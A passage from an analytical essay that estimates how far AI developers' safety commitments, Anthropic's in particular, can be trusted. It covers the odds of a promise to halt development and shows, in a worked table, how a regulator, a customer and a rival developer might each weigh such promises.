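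The same problem can arise with the starting rate. Delivery ratios for budgets are usually measured against the first published plan, so they already include the effect of later revisions. The White House scores were also measured against the original text, though the companies had made those promises within the previous 18 months or so. Anyone who starts from a budget figure should therefore allow less for revision in the third step, or use a slightly higher starting rate.

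The recipient might also count the effect of penalties twice. A developer that met its earlier goals while a law was in force may have done so partly because of that law, in which case its record already reflects the penalties. The recipient should adjust the estimate only for enforcement that applies to this promise but didn't apply to the earlier ones.

### When the promise is to halt

Anthropic's record on its dated goals is poor evidence of whether it would keep a promise to stop developing a model, because the goals demand much less of the company. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's claim that AI companies which promise an expensive safety measure always renege "as soon as the bill comes due". Yudkowsky could recall one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had promised an ethics board.

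Yudkowsky is counting from memory and has argued for years that such promises are empty. The 2026 pauses count against his claim, but developers hadn't promised most of them, so they raise b as well as d.

A recipient who finds the claim roughly right could start as if she had seen one promise kept and four broken, and count each of Anthropic's dated goals as a fifth of an observation because they resemble a halt so little. Five of the six goals judged were met, which adds 1 to the promises kept and 1.2 to the total, so d is (1 + 1) ÷ (5 + 1.2), or 0.32. With the same revision risk, the chance that the developer halts because the promise required it is 0.17. If there was a 20% chance of a halt anyway, the credibility weight is 0.08, compared with 0.33 for the same developer's promised safeguard.

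These inputs are much more debatable than the earlier ones, and someone who puts more weight on the 2026 pauses will get a higher figure. But only very optimistic assumptions would make the figure for a promise to halt as high as the one for an ordinary dated goal.

thezvi has said in advance what would change his mind. He expects Anthropic to go ahead with almost any release, and promises to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay in November is a partial test at best, since he didn't say how long "extended" is.

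### What a regulator, a customer and a rival should do

Recipients who agree on all these numbers may still make different decisions, because misplaced trust costs them different amounts. Relying on a promise is worthwhile if the chance of getting the safeguard is higher than

loss if it is missing ÷ (gain if it is there + loss if it is missing)

The decision depends on the total chance that the developer will introduce the safeguard, including the chance that it would have done so without the commitment. The credibility weight matters more to someone deciding how much credit the promise deserves. The table uses d = 0.70 and b = 0.2, with invented gains and losses. Each recipient needs the safeguard at a different time.

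| | Regulator | Customer | Rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on the promise means | Not writing a rule | Building a product on the model | Adopting the same costly safeguard |
| Needs the safeguard in | Two years | One year | Six months |
| Chance of getting it | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Gain if it is there | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss if it is missing | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Chance needed | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
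| Decision | Write the rule | Build the product | Adopt it, narrowly |

The regulator shouldn't rely on the promise even if her estimate of d is far too low. If the developer were certain to keep any promise still in force, the chance of getting the safeguard in two years would be only 0.63, because a rewrite could still remove it. Her position is worse if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. If five developers each have an independent 0.47 chance of having the safeguard, the chance that all five will have it is about 2%. The odds would be better if developers copied each other's safeguards, but competitor clauses could also lead them to drop the safeguards together.

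The customer can accept much more doubt because he can leave, but less if leaving is expensive. If he has built his whole business on one model, and his loss from a missing safeguard would be 5 instead of 1, he needs a 0.71 chance that the safeguard will be in place and shouldn't go ahead without a contract. A law firm with confidential files may be in this position, since changing supplier won't help once a file has leaked.

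The rival's decision has the narrowest margin. It can rely on the promise for six months because the other developer is fairly unlikely to rewrite it in that time. Over two years, the chance that the promise holds would drop to 0.47, the same as for the regulator and well below the 0.60 the rival needs. A rival might therefore match a safeguard for six months at a time and check the text of the other developer's commitment before each renewal.

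A rival developer can also change how likely Anthropic is to follow through on its conditional commitments, because publicly adopting a safeguard can help bring those commitments into force. This gives rivals a reason to trust each other's promises slightly more than the record alone would justify, as long as they can find out quickly when one of them stops keeping its promises. A customer's or regulator's trust has no such direct effect.
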